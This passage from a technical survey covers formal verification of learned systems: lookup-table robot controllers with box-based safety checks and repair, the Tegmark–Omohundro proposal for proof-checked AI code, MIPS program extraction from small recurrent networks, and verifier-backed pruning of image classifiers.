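Work on robot control shows most clearly what can be lost by deploying a circuit. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) trains controllers made of lookup tables. Each sensor reading becomes 63 bits, each recording whether the reading exceeds a particular threshold. The bits pass through two layers of about 1,024 tables, each with six inputs and one output bit, and the number of 1s at the end determines the strength of each action. The network computes with hard bits throughout training, so there is no soft model to round afterward, and any loss appears in the comparison with ordinary neural networks.

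The table gives the median total reward of ten trained controllers on five simulated robots. The middle column is for neural networks that store weights and intermediate values in two or three bits.

| Robot | Ordinary network | Low-precision network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
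| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The circuit loses almost no reward on four of the robots but loses 35% of the reward on HalfCheetah. The low-precision network loses only 9% there, so low precision alone probably doesn't explain the circuit's loss.

Kresse and colleagues verify circuits of this type together with the physical system they control. The check starts with boxes that contain every permitted starting state, such as all distances and speeds within a range. The sensor thresholds divide the states into regions with one action each, so the controller's action is known exactly. The check then computes a box around every state the system could reach before the next decision, splits this box along the region boundaries, and repeats. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for as many steps as the check covers. If the boxes also stop spreading to new states, it is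 safe forever.

These boxes work like complete but unsound rules. They include everything the system can do and possibly more. A proof that the boxes avoid a collision therefore also holds for the system, but a failed check may be a false alarm.

When a check fails, the method searches backwards for an action that would have avoided the problem and changes the circuit only in the affected regions. In a cruise control task, it repaired and verified all five controllers in 19 seconds on average, given only the rule that collisions were forbidden. It took two seconds when given the full set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. With the same information, a procedure that alternately retrained and checked an ordinary neural network took 29 minutes on average.

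A docking task took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One controller was safe in every test run but still needed changes in five regions before it passed. Another failed in about a quarter of its test runs from the starting area, and changes in 3,309 regions, less than 0.001% of the total, made it provably safe. The repairs did not lower the average reward in either task, and in cruise control they raised it from 2,434 to 3,861.

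The guarantees depend on the equations that describe the physical system. The cruise control proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it doesn't apply if that car brakes. The verified systems also have few variables, and they include none of the five robots in the earlier table. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to systems with more variables the most important remaining challenge.

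### Programs extracted from neural networks

Some AI safety researchers want to apply the same idea to much more powerful systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose running advanced AI only as code with a machine-checkable proof of its safety. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, AI tools would turn these into code, and secure hardware would block any code without a proof.

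Under this proposal, the code replaces the network, so safety doesn't depend on whether the two are equivalent. If the conversion gets the learned algorithm slightly wrong, the proof still covers whatever the code does. Equivalence matters for usefulness. Tegmark and Omohundro expect software that replicates a network's functionality to perform just as well, because they attribute the success of networks to learning rather than execution. This is a reasonable argument about speed, but it assumes that the replication succeeds, and they themselves describe the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify easily.

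An exact translation can be too long to use even for a single neuron, as with the soft conjunction that needed 184,756 rules. But the length depends on the target language, and general-purpose code is more flexible than a list of rules, so the extracted programs might be much shorter.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that any system without a safety proof must have a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A computer has a finite number of states, so any safety property that is true of it can in principle be proved by checking them all. But a classifier for small black-and-white images already has about $10^{236}$ possible inputs, so a system can be safe even though nobody can find the proof. Better automated theorem provers can find more of these proofs, but someone must still write down formally what the code must never do. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this is hard for a requirement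 such as not driving humanity extinct, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the extraction step on a small scale. Their system, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as memory. The 62 tasks include adding two binary numbers and summing the last few items of a list. For each task, MIPS works as follows:

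1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task.
2. It simplifies the weights and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and represents each cluster by bits or whole numbers.
4. It lists how each cluster and input lead to the next cluster, finds a short formula that fits this table, and writes a Python program.

For binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry digit. The resulting program adds column by column and carries, as people do on paper.

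MIPS found a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Some attempts failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others failed because the network used a continuous quantity, for example to decide whether a list contained more 0s or 1s. Soft logic models cause the same difficulty when they rely on values between true and false.

Michaud and colleagues dropped tasks that no network learned perfectly, and they treat a program as equivalent to its network if it is also 100% accurate on the data. By the $3/n$ rule, a perfect score on one test batch of 65,536 cases would bound the network's error rate at about 0.005%. The bound doesn't strictly apply, though, because the search accepted any network that scored 100% on at least one batch, so it could pick one that did so by chance.

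They also translated the addition program into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. The theorem is about the program and would cover the network only if the two agreed on every input. Anyone with the network could check this for addition, because there are only $2^{20}$, or about a million, pairs of ten-bit numbers. Tasks with lists of 20 whole numbers have far too many possible inputs to check them all.

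These networks are tiny. Sixteen of the tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest needed 81. The experiment shows that extraction can work when a network has learned a procedure with few distinct states. Extraction failed on almost half of these simple tasks, which is a bad sign for larger networks, but weak evidence against the whole approach because many of the attempts only just failed.

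More recent work does prove agreement with the original network, but for sub-networks rather than programs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for the part of an image classifier that is responsible for its output. They start with the whole network and try to prune one component at a time by setting its output to zero. Pruning usually relies on measured performance, but they keep a removal only if a verifier proves that the remaining sub-network's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's.

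The proof covers every image in a small neighbourhood around the chosen examples. To obtain it, Hadad and colleagues gave the network and the sub-network the same input and had the verifier search for an input on which the two differ by more than the tolerance. They also ran the same procedure with sampled images in place of the proof, then checked how many of the resulting sub-networks stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood.

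| Images | Sampled sub-networks that stayed within the tolerance | Average time with sampling | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

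All the sub-networks with a proof stayed within the tolerance, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10. So most of the sub-networks that looked faithful on samples were not faithful throughout the neighbourhood, which contained only slight variations of the chosen images. The guarantee is still far weaker than faithfulness on all inputs. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

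The same side-by-side construction could compare a soft logic model with its crisp rules, provided that the verifier can handle the soft model's arithmetic. To check a prohibition on X, the verifier only has to search for an input on which the model outputs X and the rules do not, rather than prove full equivalence. If it proves that no such input exists, the rules are complete for X, so any proof that the rules never derive X also holds for the soft model.
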